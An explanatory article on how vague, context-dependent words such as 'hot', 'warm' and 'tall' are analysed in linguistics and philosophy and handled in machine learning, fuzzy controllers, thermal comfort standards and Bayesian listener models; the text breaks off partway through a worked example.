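# Teaching AI systems what people mean by "hot", "cold" and other words whose meaning depends on context

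## Why words such as "hot" have no fixed boundary

A 10 °C day is warm in January across much of Europe and North America but cold in July, because speakers compare it with a different set of days in each month. The meanings of many everyday words, including "hot", "tall", "big", "near", "old" and "unlikely", depend on context in this way. Even in a clear context, these words have no exact boundary. People who know a day's temperature to a tenth of a degree can still hesitate over whether to call it warm. Philosophers and linguists call this lack of an exact boundary vagueness.

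Words such as "hot" are a practical problem for artificial intelligence (AI). A computer can easily test whether a temperature exceeds 16 °C, but people seldom give instructions in that form. They ask for a warm room, a small portion or a respectful reply, and rely on the listener to work out what would count. Researchers have tried to teach machines to do this with hand-written rules, labelled examples, questions put to a user, and training on very large amounts of text. Much of the difficulty comes from how people use these words with one another.

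### Degrees, thresholds and comparison classes

"Hot" is a gradable adjective, meaning that it applies by degree and has a comparative form, "hotter". The usual analysis in semantics, the branch of linguistics that studies meaning, gives each gradable adjective a scale. A thing's degree is its position on that scale, which for "hot" is a temperature. The sentence "x is hot" is then true when

degree of x > θ

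where θ (theta) is a threshold that context supplies. Égré (2026), in *Vagueness*, describes the threshold of "tall" as an open parameter and contrasts the word with "taller than 173 cm", where the speaker has filled in the number. The two expressions also affect a listener differently. Someone who hears "taller than 173 cm" can rule out every height up to that figure. Someone who hears "tall" rules out no height completely, but now thinks the greater heights more likely than before. A vague word can therefore carry information without a fixed boundary.

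Comparatives such as "hotter" need no threshold. In *The Sorites Paradox in Linguistics*, Kennedy supposes that Kim is 90 cm tall and Lee is 89.5 cm. "Kim is taller than Lee" is true and natural. "Kim is tall compared to Lee" sounds wrong, although it also seems to require only that Kim have the greater height. Any difference in height is enough for "taller", but "tall" requires a difference large enough to matter. A machine with a thermometer can therefore apply "hotter" correctly without being able to apply "hot".

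Linguists disagree about parts of this analysis. If the basic meaning of "tall" relates a thing to a degree, we would expect some language to mark the plain adjective with a word or ending, as many languages mark the comparative. Kennedy reports that no known language does this and that nobody has explained why. Other linguists derive the comparative from the plain adjective. On their account, Kim is taller than Lee if some way of drawing the line for "tall" counts Kim as tall and Lee as not tall. This account has trouble when the two differ by half a centimetre, because it needs a line between them that speakers refuse to draw. On either account, context has to settle something that the dictionary meaning leaves open.

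Context matters most because it supplies the comparison class, the set of things against which the speaker judges. Tessler and Goodman (2022) observe in *Warm (for Winter)* that speakers usually leave this class unstated and listeners fill it in almost without noticing. The researchers explain this as Bayesian reasoning about what a speaker would bother to mention. The class may be a category, such as winter days or basketball players, or whatever is in view. Tessler and Goodman cite experiments in which children as young as two and a half accepted a small mitten as "big" when the other mittens on the table were tiny. Purpose also matters, since a shirt too small for any person can be big for the doll that will wear it.

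Temperature words refer to very different temperatures in different settings. Wright and Purver, in *The Geography of Temperature Space*, compare their use for weather, dining, cookery and cosmology, and suggest that "hot" and "warm" shift more between these settings than "cool" and "cold" do. The meanings also vary within each setting. For example, a cold dish is normally warmer than a cold drink.

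The threshold also depends on who is judging. Égré cites studies in which a 16-year-old and a 50-year-old judge differed on what age counts as "old", and in which people's own height partly influenced whom they called tall.

The comparison class does not determine how far above the rest a thing must be for a word such as "tall" to apply. Kennedy explains why "tall" cannot simply mean "above average in height". People readily accept that a very slight difference in height can leave one person at or above the average and another below it, but they resist the idea that such a difference can make one person tall and the other not. Linguists have therefore proposed looser conditions, for example that the degree must be "significantly" above the norm or must "stand out". These fit the way people talk better, but they explain one vague word with another.

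"Hot" and "tall" are relative adjectives, whose thresholds move with the comparison class. By contrast, Wright and Purver classify "boiling" and "freezing" as limit adjectives, which have strict definitions when people use them literally. Whether water is boiling, for example, does not depend on the season or the observer. The word becomes graded only when a speaker exaggerates, as in "it's boiling outside".

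Words such as "straight" and "bent" lie between the two, because they have comparatives but take their standard from an end of the scale. If one thing is more bent than another, it must be bent, but a person can be taller than another without being tall. Kennedy and McNally, in *Scale Structure, Degree Modification, and the Semantics of Gradable Predicates*, distinguish closed scales, which have such an end point, from open scales, which do not. The distinction matters when giving a machine a task, because "empty the bin" specifies when the job is finished and "make the pile small" does not.

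Other words, such as "healthy", "good" and "intelligent", combine several scales. Health involves blood pressure, weight, temperature and more, and the meaning of "healthy" does not determine how much each one counts. This makes even the comparative "healthier" uncertain. In an example that Kennedy takes from the linguist Timothy Grinsell, Kim may count as healthier than Lee because of her blood pressure, and Lee as healthier than Pat because of his weight, but it does not follow that Kim is healthier than Pat. For such words, a designer has to choose the features and their weights to get a single scale before setting a threshold.

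### Borderline cases and the sorites paradox

Naming the comparison class removes much of the uncertainty about a word, but not all of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* points out that "tall" still has borderline cases after a speaker narrows it to "tall for an eighteenth-century French man". A borderline case is one where the word neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply.

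Some cases are doubtful only because we lack evidence. Murder inquiries sometimes stalled because the suspect had an identical twin, until detectives learned that identical twins have different fingerprints. Other cases remain doubtful however much evidence we gather. For example, counting every grain in a pile of sand does not reveal the smallest number that makes a heap.

The sorites paradox takes its name from the Greek *soros*, "heap", and is traditionally credited to Eubulides, a philosopher of the fourth century BC. In a version about temperature, the first premise is that a day at 35 °C is hot, and the second is that a day one tenth of a degree cooler than a hot day is also hot. Each application of the second premise seems harmless, but 350 of them lead to the absurd conclusion that a day at 0 °C is hot.

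The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) sets out the main replies:

- **Epistemicism.** "Hot" has an exact boundary, which the overall pattern of usage fixes and which nobody can discover, so one of the steps is simply false. This keeps classical logic intact, but even supporters grant that the hidden boundary is hard to believe in.
- **Supervaluationism.** Usage leaves the boundary undecided, and a sentence is true only if it is true on every acceptable way of drawing the line. The view has to accept that there is a cut-off although no particular temperature is the cut-off.
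- **Degree theories.** Truth itself comes in degrees, so that "this day is hot" might be true to degree 0.7. Fuzzy logic is the best-known system of this type. Critics ask what could make the right number 0.7 and not 0.71.
- **Contextualism.** The boundary shifts as a speaker moves along the series, so that it never falls between the two cases under consideration. One objection is that this explains the behaviour of speakers and leaves the original argument untouched.

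Philosophers have not settled the matter, and a programmer could not use any of the four accounts to choose a cutoff. Adding a third answer, "borderline", to "hot" and "not hot" does not help much, because it replaces one boundary with two and people are unsure where those lie as well.

In 1907 the mathematician Émile Borel published an idea that is closer to current engineering practice. He thought it was a mistake to demand a yes or no answer about whether something is a heap, and proposed using probability to represent how speakers vary. Égré illustrates this with a threshold for "tall" that varies around 180 cm in a bell curve with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 5 cm. A man's chance of counting as tall then rises smoothly with his height instead of jumping at a single point, from 16 percent at 175 cm to 50 percent at 180 cm and 84 percent at 185 cm.

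### Categories without definitions

Nouns raise similar problems, though they have no obvious scale. Noba's *Categories and Concepts*, a psychology teaching text, uses "dog" to show a problem with the traditional view that a category is defined by features that every member must have and that together are enough for membership. Some dogs have three legs and some do not bark, so "a four-legged animal that barks" does not cover every dog. The features that all dogs do share, such as breathing and having blood, also belong to many other animals.

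Membership in ordinary categories is often a matter of degree. In psychology, an item's typicality is how good an example of its category people judge it to be. Chairs are highly typical furniture, unlike vases. People are less certain that less typical items belong to a category, and they sometimes change their answers. Noba describes a 1978 experiment in which Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg asked people the same membership questions twice, two weeks apart. On borderline questions, such as whether an olive is a fruit, people changed their answers up to 22 percent of the time.

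An object also belongs to many categories at once. The same animal is a poodle, a dog and a mammal, but most people will call it a dog. "Dog" is the basic-level name, the one people prefer by default. When Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues showed people pictures in 1976 and asked for the first name that came to mind, they collected 1,595 basic-level names, 14 more specific ones and one more general one. The preferred level also depends on the observer, and birdwatchers tend to say "sparrow" where others say "bird".

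One theory of how people classify things without definitions is that they keep a summary of each category, in the form of a list of weighted features, and check how well a new item matches it. Another is that they remember individual examples and judge how close a new item is to them. *Concepts*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, suggests that both theories may be needed to explain the experiments. People also use their knowledge of causes. According to the same encyclopedia, children say that an animal born a skunk is still a skunk after it has come to look and behave like a cat, so they cannot be classifying by resemblance alone.

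People who build AI systems face a similar choice between stating a rule and supplying examples. A rule can be inspected, but someone has to find it first, and nobody has found one for "dog" or "furniture". Examples are much easier to provide, and most of modern machine learning depends on them.

### What this means for machine learning

In the simplest form of machine learning, people label many examples, marking one day "warm" and another "not warm". Training adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. This kind of model is called a classifier, and it normally returns a probability for each label when given a new case.

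Learning from examples avoids the need for a definition, but it does not remove the vagueness. Égré considers a classifier for pictures of plants. It may give two species nearly equal scores, or give every species a very low score because the plant resembles nothing in the training set. Even with only two labels, somebody must decide what probability is high enough for a yes, and that depends partly on how harmful each kind of error would be. A device that warns people about hot surfaces should probably do so even at a low probability, since a burn is worse than a false alarm.

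A separate problem arises when the training data omit the comparison class. Take a place where daily temperatures over the whole year have a mean of 12 °C and a standard deviation of 8 °C, while winter days have a mean of 3 °C and a standard deviation of 4 °C. Suppose that people call a day warm when it lies more than half a standard deviation above the mean of the comparison class. (This rule is sharper than real usage, but it keeps the arithmetic simple.) The two thresholds are

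whole year: 12 + 0.5 × 8 = 16 °C

winter: 3 + 0.5 × 4 = 5 °C

A day at 10 °C is therefore not warm for the year, and it is warm for winter.

Suppose a classifier learns only from temperatures and labels. Half of its examples are winter days that people compared with the rest of winter, and the other half are days from all seasons that people compared with the whole year. If the temperatures in each half follow a bell curve, about 31 percent of the examples at 10 °C are labeled "warm", and a classifier that fits the data well will return a probability of 0.31. That probability is wrong for both groups, because 10 °C was definitely warm to the people who had winter in mind and definitely not warm to the others.

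A single cut-off does no better. At 10.5 °C, halfway between the two thresholds, it mislabels about 28 percent of the winter examples and 27 percent of the others. Raising it to 16 °C removes the errors for the year but mislabels nearly every warm winter day. More data of the same kind would not help either, because the labels conflict at every temperature between 5 and 16 °C. The classifier can learn the two thresholds separately if each example also records whether the person was thinking of winter or of the year.

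Written text often leaves out the same information. "The water is hot" does not give a temperature, and the surrounding words may fit "cold" equally well. Lorge and Pierrehumbert (2023), in *Not wacky vs. definitely wacky*, explain that "hot" contains a hidden variable, and that such words occur in so many contexts that the context gives little information about which one the speaker chose. Text does give some information about their relative strength. Lorge and Pierrehumbert cite a 2020 study in which BERT, a 2018 language model (a neural network trained to predict text), was fairly successful at ranking adjectives by strength, as in "warm", "hot" and "scalding". Such a ranking can be correct without specifying the temperature at which each word starts to apply.

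Disagreement between people can look the same in the data as a missing input, but it is a different problem. Suppose everyone judges warmth relative to winter temperatures, but half set the threshold for "warm" at 4 °C and half at 6 °C. A day at 5 °C will receive equal numbers of "warm" and "not warm" labels, and the classifier will return 0.5. Recording who gave each label would allow the classifier to predict each person's answer, but would not show which group was right. Possibly neither group is wrong, since Égré counts much disagreement over vague words as permissible. People in McCloskey and Glucksberg's experiment also contradicted their own earlier answers, and information about the item or the person may not explain why.

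A researcher cannot tell from a probability of 0.5 alone which of these problems produced it. To find out, they can state the comparison class and put the question again to several people, and to the same people on different days. Any disagreement that disappears was due to missing context. If some remains, somebody has to decide whose threshold the machine should use, or whether it should ask.

The choice of threshold also affects how a machine acts. Many AI agents learn from a reward function, a rule that scores states or actions and represents the agent's goal. A designer who wants a kitchen robot to serve food and drinks cold needs a rule that turns a temperature into a score. If the designer takes the threshold from cold drinks, a salad at the temperature diners expect will score zero, and training will push the robot to chill it further.

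## Hot and cold in thermostats, fuzzy controllers and comfort standards

Heating and cooling equipment has to act on "hot" and "cold", so engineers worked out usable definitions of these words long before machine learning became common. A household thermostat compares the room's temperature with a fixed one. A fuzzy controller uses a curve that rises gradually from "not hot" to "hot". Comfort standards for offices and other buildings predict how hot or cold a group of people would say the room is.

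### The thermostat

The computer scientist John McCarthy used the thermostat to discuss when it makes sense to say that a machine has beliefs. The thermostat he describes in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the set temperature, turns it off when the room is a degree above, and leaves it as it is in between. If someone sets it to 20 °C, the heating starts at 19 °C and stops at 21 °C. At 20 °C the heating may be on or off, depending on which limit the room reached last.

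McCarthy attributed to this thermostat three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. In a popular version, the last belief is that the room is "just right". That wording comes from the philosopher John Searle, who disputed McCarthy's claim. Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reprints Searle's account.

McCarthy accepted that people can understand a thermostat without mentioning beliefs. He thought it legitimate to describe one as having beliefs because the description conveys information about the machine's state and fits every thermostat, however it measures temperature. The description can also help with repairs. When the upstairs of his house grew too hot, he considered whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed that the rooms were cold, or the furnace thermostat wrongly believed that the water was cold. Both thermostats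 were working correctly, and the fault was a stuck valve.

McCarthy added that a thermostat need not understand the concept "too cold". The person who sets the dial chooses the threshold, based on the season, how the room is used and what they are wearing. If that person puts on a coat, or leaves and someone else comes in, the threshold does not change.

A controller can also measure the temperature in the wrong place. In notes preserved in the SAILDART archive (1983), McCarthy copied a warning from the instructions for an electric blanket. A control left in a cold draught on a window sill will "think" the whole room is cold and overheat the bed.

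### Fuzzy sets and fuzzy control

The thermostat turns the heating off at 21 °C but leaves it on at 20.9 °C, although few people would notice the difference. An ordinary set also has an exact boundary, since it either contains a thing or does not. In *Fuzzy Sets*, Lotfi Zadeh (1965), an electrical engineer at Berkeley, proposed a type of set better suited to words without exact boundaries. A fuzzy set is defined by a membership function, which gives each thing a grade between 0 and 1. In Zadeh's example of numbers "much greater than 1", 5 has a grade of 0.01, 10 has a grade of 0.2, 100 has a grade of 0.95 and 500 has a grade of 1.

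Zadeh also defined what happens when people combine such sets:

- The grade for "not A" is 1 minus the grade for A.
- The grade for "A and B" is the smaller of the two grades.
- The grade for "A or B" is the larger of the two grades.

Engineers could use these definitions to turn instructions in ordinary words into machine settings. In 1980, Zadeh listed industrial process control and medical diagnosis among the uses of his theory.

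Suppose a designer wants a fan to follow the rule "if the room is hot and humid, run at full speed", and otherwise to stay off. The designer first draws a curve for "hot" that is 0 up to 20 °C, 1 from 30 °C, and a straight line in between:

hot(T) = (T − 20) / 10

The curve for "humid" rises in the same way from 0 at 40 percent relative humidity to 1 at 80 percent. In a room at 26 °C and 70 percent humidity, the grades are

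hot: (26 − 20) / 10 = 0.6

humid: (70 − 40) / 40 = 0.75

hot and humid: min(0.6, 0.75) = 0.6

The opposite condition, "not hot or not humid", has the grade max(0.4, 0.25) = 0.4. The controller then takes an average of the two fan speeds, weighted by these grades. If full speed is 1,000 revolutions per minute, the fan runs at

0.6 × 1,000 + 0.4 × 0 = 600 revolutions per minute

At 27 °C the fan would run at 700. Its speed rises smoothly with the temperature, without the jump a thermostat would produce. Above 27.5 °C the fan stays at 750 because humidity has the lower grade.

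The arithmetic is exact, but it depends on curves that a designer has to choose. Zadeh called a membership function "precise, albeit subjective", and his definitions don't include a method for finding the right one. If a second designer thinks that "hot" should start at 24 °C instead of 20 °C, the grade at 26 °C falls to 0.33 and the fan slows to about 330 revolutions per minute. Neither curve would be useful in a sauna. The designer also has to choose how to interpret "and". Zadeh defined another way to combine sets, by multiplying their grades, and with the original curves this would run the fan at 450 revolutions per minute.

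Zadeh described fuzzy sets as "completely nonstatistical". He did not intend a grade to be the share of people who call 26 °C hot, although a designer could poll people and set the curve that way, much as soft labels record how many people chose each answer. His rules also treat grades differently from probabilities. At 26 °C, for example, "hot and not hot" has a grade of 0.4, while the probability that one person both calls the room hot and does not is zero. A grade of 0.6 therefore has no agreed meaning outside the controller, and the designer can only adjust the curves until the people in the room no longer complain.

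### A predicted vote

The Danish engineer P. O. Fanger based his definition on what people said about the temperature. In the 1960s he built a model from experiments in climate chambers, rooms in which researchers control the air and ask volunteers how they feel. Two widely used standards adopted it: ISO 7730, from the International Organization for Standardization, and Standard 55 of ASHRAE, an American society of heating and cooling engineers. The volunteers' answers fall on a seven-point scale:

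| Vote | Meaning |
|---|---|
| −3 | cold |
| −2 | cool |
| −1 | slightly cool |
| 0 | neutral |
| +1 | slightly warm |
| +2 | warm |
| +3 | hot |

The model's main output is the predicted mean vote (PMV), the average answer a large group would give in the same conditions. ISO's *Ergonomics of the thermal environment* (2025), the current edition of ISO 7730, lists six inputs. Four describe the room (air temperature, the average temperature of the surrounding surfaces, air speed and humidity), and two describe the people in it (physical activity and clothing). The model estimates the balance between the heat the body produces and the heat it loses, then converts this balance into a vote. It can therefore give different answers for the same room, such as "slightly cool" for someone sitting in a shirt and "warm" for someone carrying boxes in a coat.

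A second formula converts the average vote into the predicted percentage dissatisfied (PPD), the share of people likely to find the room too warm or too cold:

PPD = 100 − 95 · exp(−0.03353 · PMV⁴ − 0.2179 · PMV²)

Here exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Three values show how quickly dissatisfaction grows:

PMV = 0: PPD = 100 − 95 × 1 = 5 percent

PMV = 0.5: PPD = 100 − 95 × 0.945 = 10.2 percent

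PMV = 1: PPD = 100 − 95 × 0.778 = 26.1 percent

According to RWTH Aachen University, the formula is based on data from more than 1,000 people, and ISO 7730 recommends keeping PPD to about 10 percent. That allows the average vote to be up to about half a point from neutral.

PPD never falls below 5 percent because some people vote far from neutral even when the average vote is 0. The model counts people as dissatisfied if they vote at least two points from neutral. If individual answers follow a bell curve around the average with a standard deviation of 0.77, and answers more than 1.5 points from neutral round to at least two, then about 5 percent of people are dissatisfied when the average is 0, 10 percent when it is 0.5 and 26 percent when it is 1. These figures nearly match Fanger's formula. When the average is 0, half of the dissatisfied people are too warm and half are too cold, so heating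 the room would help one half but make more people too warm.

### How well the model predicts real votes

The climate chambers were much more tightly controlled than ordinary buildings. *Analysis of the accuracy on PMV* (Cheung, Schiavon and colleagues, 2019) tested the model in practice, using a database of more than 50 field studies from around the world. The database contained 56,771 records with both a person's vote and a PMV for the conditions at the time. The PMV, rounded to the nearest point on the scale, matched the vote in 34 percent of cases.

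An accuracy of 34 percent is better than random guessing among seven answers, which would be right 14 percent of the time, but worse than always answering "neutral" regardless of the room. Because 23,035 of the votes were "neutral", that rule would have been right about 41 percent of the time.

The model did worst at the cold end of the scale. When it predicted "cold", only 7 percent of people said they were cold. In rooms it rated cool or cold, more than half of the votes were neutral or warmer.

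Fanger designed PMV to predict the average of a group, so individual votes are a harder test than he intended. Cheung and colleagues therefore also compared it with average votes. For each one-point increase in PMV, the average vote rose by only about 0.4 points. The model predicted strong sensations in rooms that people described in much milder terms.

Some of the error may come from the inputs. Field researchers often have to estimate clothing and activity, and Cheung and colleagues could not separate mistakes in these estimates from mistakes in the model. But a building manager would have to estimate them too. Cheung and colleagues also fitted a model that used only air temperature. It was right 43 percent of the time, slightly better than always answering "neutral", and its "neutral" range ran from 18 to 30 °C.

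Another likely cause is that people adapt by changing their clothes, opening windows and getting used to the local climate. In 2002 Fanger and a colleague, Jørn Toftum, proposed an "expectancy factor" for buildings without air conditioning in warm climates. The user multiplies PMV by this fraction, so a factor of 0.5 would turn a prediction of "warm" (+2) into "slightly warm" (+1). The factor works like a crude comparison class, since people who expect heat use a milder word for the same conditions. Cheung and colleagues suggest that a similar correction might suit buildings everywhere.

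Feeling hot also differs from feeling too hot. The seven-point scale measures how hot or cold people feel, while the beliefs McCarthy ascribed to thermostats are about whether a room is too hot or too cold. PPD has to convert one into the other. Cheung and colleagues found that this conversion worked fairly well with people's actual votes between −1 and +1 but failed with PMV. In rooms where PMV was neutral, people rated the conditions unacceptable in about a quarter of their votes, compared with the 5 percent that PPD predicts. In rooms where PMV was cool or cold, they rated the conditions acceptable in nearly three quarters of their votes. ASHRAE removed PPD from its standard in 2017.

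People do not always want to feel neutral. In tropical, arid and continental climates, dissatisfaction was lowest among people who felt slightly cool. Even if PMV were accurate, a control system that aimed only to keep it at zero could therefore use energy to change rooms that people already liked.

### Whose metabolism?

PMV's activity input is metabolic rate, the rate at which the body produces heat. Designers usually take it from a table of standard values. Kingma and van Marken Lichtenbelt (2015), in *Energy consumption in buildings and female thermal demand*, argue that these values describe an average man and may overestimate women's metabolic rate by up to 35 percent. An overestimate makes the model predict that a woman will feel warmer than she does, so a designer who relies on the prediction will make the room too cold for her.

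The International Institute of Refrigeration's *Gender disparity in air-conditioned offices?* describes the assumed person as a 40-year-old man weighing 70 kg. It reports that researchers measured 16 lightly clothed women and found that women preferred temperatures about 3 °C higher than men did. Sixteen people are too few to establish new values for half the population, but the study shows how a table of seemingly neutral physical quantities can build one group's idea of "warm" into a standard.

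The dispute is more about the metabolic rate that designers enter than about the formula itself. Kingma and van Marken Lichtenbelt want designers to use actual metabolic rates, which the existing model can accept. ISO still describes its method as applicable to healthy men and women. The 2025 edition omits the earlier text on adaptation and diversity, which the committee moved to a separate guideline, according to an ISO draft. Even with better averages for women and men, large differences would remain within each group.

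### Personal comfort models

Engineers have tried to handle these differences by training a separate model for each person, called a personal comfort model. The training data are the person's repeated answers to a question about the temperature, together with measurements such as room temperature, humidity and heart rate. The question is usually whether the person wants to be cooler, warmer or neither, so the model predicts this preference without first predicting a word such as "hot".

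*From Thermal Preference Prediction to Adaptive Thermal Intervention* (2026) reports that in research from 2020 to 2025, personal models beat PMV by more than 30 to 50 percent in accuracy. But PMV is a weak baseline, since always answering "neutral" can beat it. Hirsch, Ceplak and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Thermal Comfort Cohort Models*, added simpler baselines, including one that ignored all the measurements and always gave the person's most common answer, and another that gave random answers in roughly the proportions the person normally used.

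The researchers tested these methods on data from 20 people in Singapore who had answered questions for six months. The table gives the median result across people. The balanced score gives equal weight to "cooler", "no change" and "warmer", so a method scores well only if it identifies all three.

| Method | Share of answers correct | Balanced score (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Personal comfort model | 0.74 | 0.51 |
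| Person's most common answer | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| Random answers in the person's usual proportions | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| PMV | 0.51 | 0.33 |

The personal model was right 45 percent more often than PMV, which fits the earlier reports, but only 6 percent more often than the rule that repeated each person's usual answer. Most of its advantage over PMV therefore came from learning that usual answer, and little came from predicting when the person would give a different one.

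One participant answered "no change" 225 times out of 231. The personal model was right 97 percent of the time, but it missed all six occasions when the person wanted the temperature to change, which were the ones a heating system would have needed to detect.

The balanced scores suggest that personal models learn something about when people want a change. They beat all the simple methods in Singapore, and again in a new study by Hirsch and colleagues, in which smartwatches prompted 72 people for their preference seven times a day for four weeks. But their balanced score in the new study was only 0.41, and they were right 78 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for always predicting the most common answer.

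A shortage of useful examples may explain these modest results. Earlier researchers had suggested that about 60 answers per person were enough, but Hirsch and colleagues found that performance did not clearly level off even for the participants who gave the most answers. In the four-week study, each person's rarest answer appeared about seven times on average. Buildings keep most people comfortable most of the time, so ordinary life produces few examples of anyone being too hot or too cold. The researchers recommend experiments that vary the temperature deliberately.

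Hirsch and colleagues also tested the cohort comfort model, which uses data from similar people to predict a new person's comfort. The original study, led by Matias Quintana, had reported improvements from grouping people by their early answers, and smaller ones from grouping them by questionnaires on personality and life satisfaction. The replication, which Quintana co-authored, did not support this. Every cohort model did worse on the balanced score than random answers drawn in the person's usual proportions. When the researchers grouped the Singapore participants by life satisfaction, predictions were better for people they had deliberately put in the wrong group than for those in the right one.

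### Overlapping words, modifiers and stretching scales

People also use temperature words in ways that controllers and comfort scales represent poorly. Wright and Purver examined these uses to help programmers store word meanings in a computer. They started from the theory of conceptual spaces, in which each word has a prototype, or best example, at a point on a scale. In the simplest version, each word covers all the points closer to its prototype than to any other word's prototype.

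Wright and Purver doubt that temperature words divide the scale into separate ranges. People can call some temperatures either hot or warm, and others either warm or mild. A thermostat's three states cannot overlap like this. On the seven-point scale, someone who would accept either "warm" or "slightly warm" has to pick one, and a test of accuracy counts the other as an error. Fuzzy sets can overlap, so a designer could give 28 °C a grade of 0.8 for "hot" and 0.6 for "warm", but the grades would not determine which word a speaker would choose.

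Modifiers such as "very" are a further difficulty. "Very" moves "hot" up the scale and "cold" down it, but it moves "mild" towards the middle. "Quite" puts an upper limit on "hot", so people wouldn't normally call the surface of the Sun "quite hot", although it is hot. "Quite mild" covers two separate ranges, one cooler than "mild" and one warmer.

A program therefore cannot handle "very" by adding a few degrees. Designers of fuzzy systems often square the grade instead, so a room with a grade of 0.6 for "hot" gets 0.36 for "very hot". Squaring also works for "mild" and "cold", because it always narrows the curve. But a room with a grade of 1 for "hot" also gets 1 for "very hot", so the system cannot represent a room that is definitely hot but not very hot. The seven-point scale includes "slightly" as a fixed step of one point and allows no other modifiers.

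The gaps between words on the scale also change unevenly from one setting to another, so a designer cannot convert a set of curves for rooms into one for ovens by adding the same number of degrees to each. Wright and Purver note that prototypes may have to move by orders of magnitude when a speaker turns from the weather to the stars. Some words belong mainly to one setting, such as "mild" for weather and "lukewarm" for food. "Lukewarm" also usually implies disapproval, which a temperature reading cannot capture. Wright and Purver base all this on their analysis of English, not on experiments, so the positions they give for the words are approximate.

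Even comparatives, which need no threshold, can convey more than which of two temperatures is higher. "Hotter", "warmer" and "less cold" all describe the higher one, but speakers tend to choose "less cold" when both are cold. Someone who asks for a bedroom to be "less cold" may therefore want a different temperature from someone who asks for it to be "hotter", although a thermostat with only an up button receives the same signal from both.

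## "Warm for winter": how a listener works out the comparison

A listener who hears "it's warm" usually has to guess what the temperature is being compared with, and the guess depends on the adjective. In January, "it's warm" suggests a comparison with other winter days, while "it's cold" suggests a comparison with the whole year. Tessler and Goodman modelled this guess mathematically and tested the model on 750 people. The model combines a simple meaning for "warm" with information about typical temperatures, and infers the comparison from what a speaker would think worth mentioning. Unlike a classifier, it does not learn from labelled examples of warm days.

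### The uncertain threshold

The model is a Rational Speech Act (RSA) model, a type that Frank and Goodman introduced in 2012. RSA models are Bayesian, meaning that they start with a probability for each possibility and revise it in the light of evidence, which here is what someone said. The imagined listener considers what an informative speaker would have said in each possible situation, and favours the situations in which the speaker would probably have chosen the words that were used.

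Lassiter and Goodman extended RSA to gradable adjectives in 2013. They kept the usual rule that a thing is tall if its height exceeds a threshold θ, but their listener does not know θ. The listener starts by treating every threshold as equally likely, then works out the threshold and the height together on hearing "tall".

*Fixing free parameters*, a textbook chapter on these models, illustrates the method with book prices. There are eight possible prices, from 2 to 30 in steps of 4, and the middle ones are the most common. The speaker can call the book expensive or say nothing, which takes less effort. At a threshold of 2, every book would count as expensive, so the word would give no information and a sensible speaker would seldom use it. At a threshold of 30, the word would be very informative but would apply to only one book in 20. A threshold between these extremes better explains why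 the speaker called the book expensive. With the chapter's settings, the most probable threshold is 22, and the listener's average estimate of the price rises from 16 to about 21.

The listener remains unsure, however. The threshold of 22 has a probability of only 17 percent, and 18 is almost as likely. A book that costs 18 has about a 66 percent chance of counting as expensive, which is how the model represents a borderline case. If laptop prices replace book prices, the same calculation gives higher probable thresholds without changing the meaning of "expensive", but someone has to tell the listener which prices to use.

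### Adding the comparison class

Tessler and Goodman removed that requirement by making the listener infer the comparison class too. Their model has three parts. It starts with an imaginary literal listener, L₀, who knows the comparison class and takes the words at face value:

L₀(x, θ | u, c) ∝ δ(u, x, θ) · P(x | c) · P(θ)

Here x is the temperature, u is the utterance, c is the comparison class and θ is the threshold. P(x | c) is the probability of each temperature within the comparison class, and P(θ) is the same for every threshold. The term δ(u, x, θ) is 1 if the utterance is true and 0 if it is false. "Warm" is true when x > θ, and "cold" is true when x < θ. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so each result must be divided by the total to make the probabilities add up to 1. Adding these up over all the thresholds gives the probability of each temperature, L₀(x | u, c).

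Next comes a speaker, S₁, who knows the temperature and can say "warm", say "cold" or stay silent:

S₁(u | x, c) ∝ exp(α · (ln L₀(x | u, c) − cost(u)))

This speaker prefers options that lead the literal listener to give the true temperature a high probability. The cost term is the effort of speaking. If all three options take the same effort, the formula simplifies to L₀(x | u, c) raised to the power α. The number α controls how reliably the speaker picks the best option. At zero the choice is random, and at very high values the speaker nearly always picks the most informative option.

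The pragmatic listener, L₁, stands for a real person who hears the utterance and reasons about why the speaker chose it:

L₁(x, c | u, k) ∝ P(c | k) · P(x | k) · S₁(u | x, c)

The symbol k stands for what the listener knows about the thing being discussed, here that it is a winter day. P(x | k) is the probability of each temperature on such a day. P(c | k) is the probability that the speaker would use each comparison class, before the speaker says anything. Because k and c are separate, the listener can know that it is winter and still think the speaker is comparing the day with the whole year.

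### An example with three temperatures

A small example shows how the parts fit together. Suppose that only three temperatures are possible, with these probabilities:

| | 0 °C | 10 °C | 20 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter days | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| All days of the year | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The threshold is either 5 °C or 15 °C, with equal probability. A day at 0 °C is never warm, a day at 10 °C is warm under one of the two thresholds, and a day at 20 °C is warm under both. "Cold" works the other way round. All three options take the speaker the same effort, α is 1, and the two comparison classes are equally likely before the listener hears anything.

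If the comparison class is winter and the speaker says "warm", the literal listener multiplies the winter probability of each temperature by the share of thresholds that make "warm" true:

0 °C: 0.6 × 0 = 0

10 °C: 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15

20 °C: 0.1 × 1 = 0.1

Dividing by the total of 0.25 gives probabilities of 0, 0.6 and 0.4. The same steps for "cold" give 0.8, 0.2 and 0. Silence leaves the winter probabilities unchanged.

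Now suppose that the day is in fact at 10 °C. "Warm" would lead the literal listener to give this temperature a probability of 0.6, "cold" would lead to 0.2 and silence to 0.3. The speaker therefore says "warm" with a probability of 0.6 / 1.1 = 0.55. If the comparison class is the year instead, all three options lead to 0.5, and the probability of "warm" falls to one third. Repeating this for each temperature gives the speaker's probability of using each word:

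| Temperature | "Warm", winter in mind | "Warm", year in mind | "Cold", winter in mind | "Cold", year in mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 °C | 0 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| 10 °C | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| 20 °C | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |

The pragmatic listener does not know the temperature but does know that it is winter, and so weights each row by its winter probability:

"warm", winter in mind: 0.3 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.24

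"warm", year in mind: 0.3 × 0.33 + 0.1 × 0.67 = 0.17

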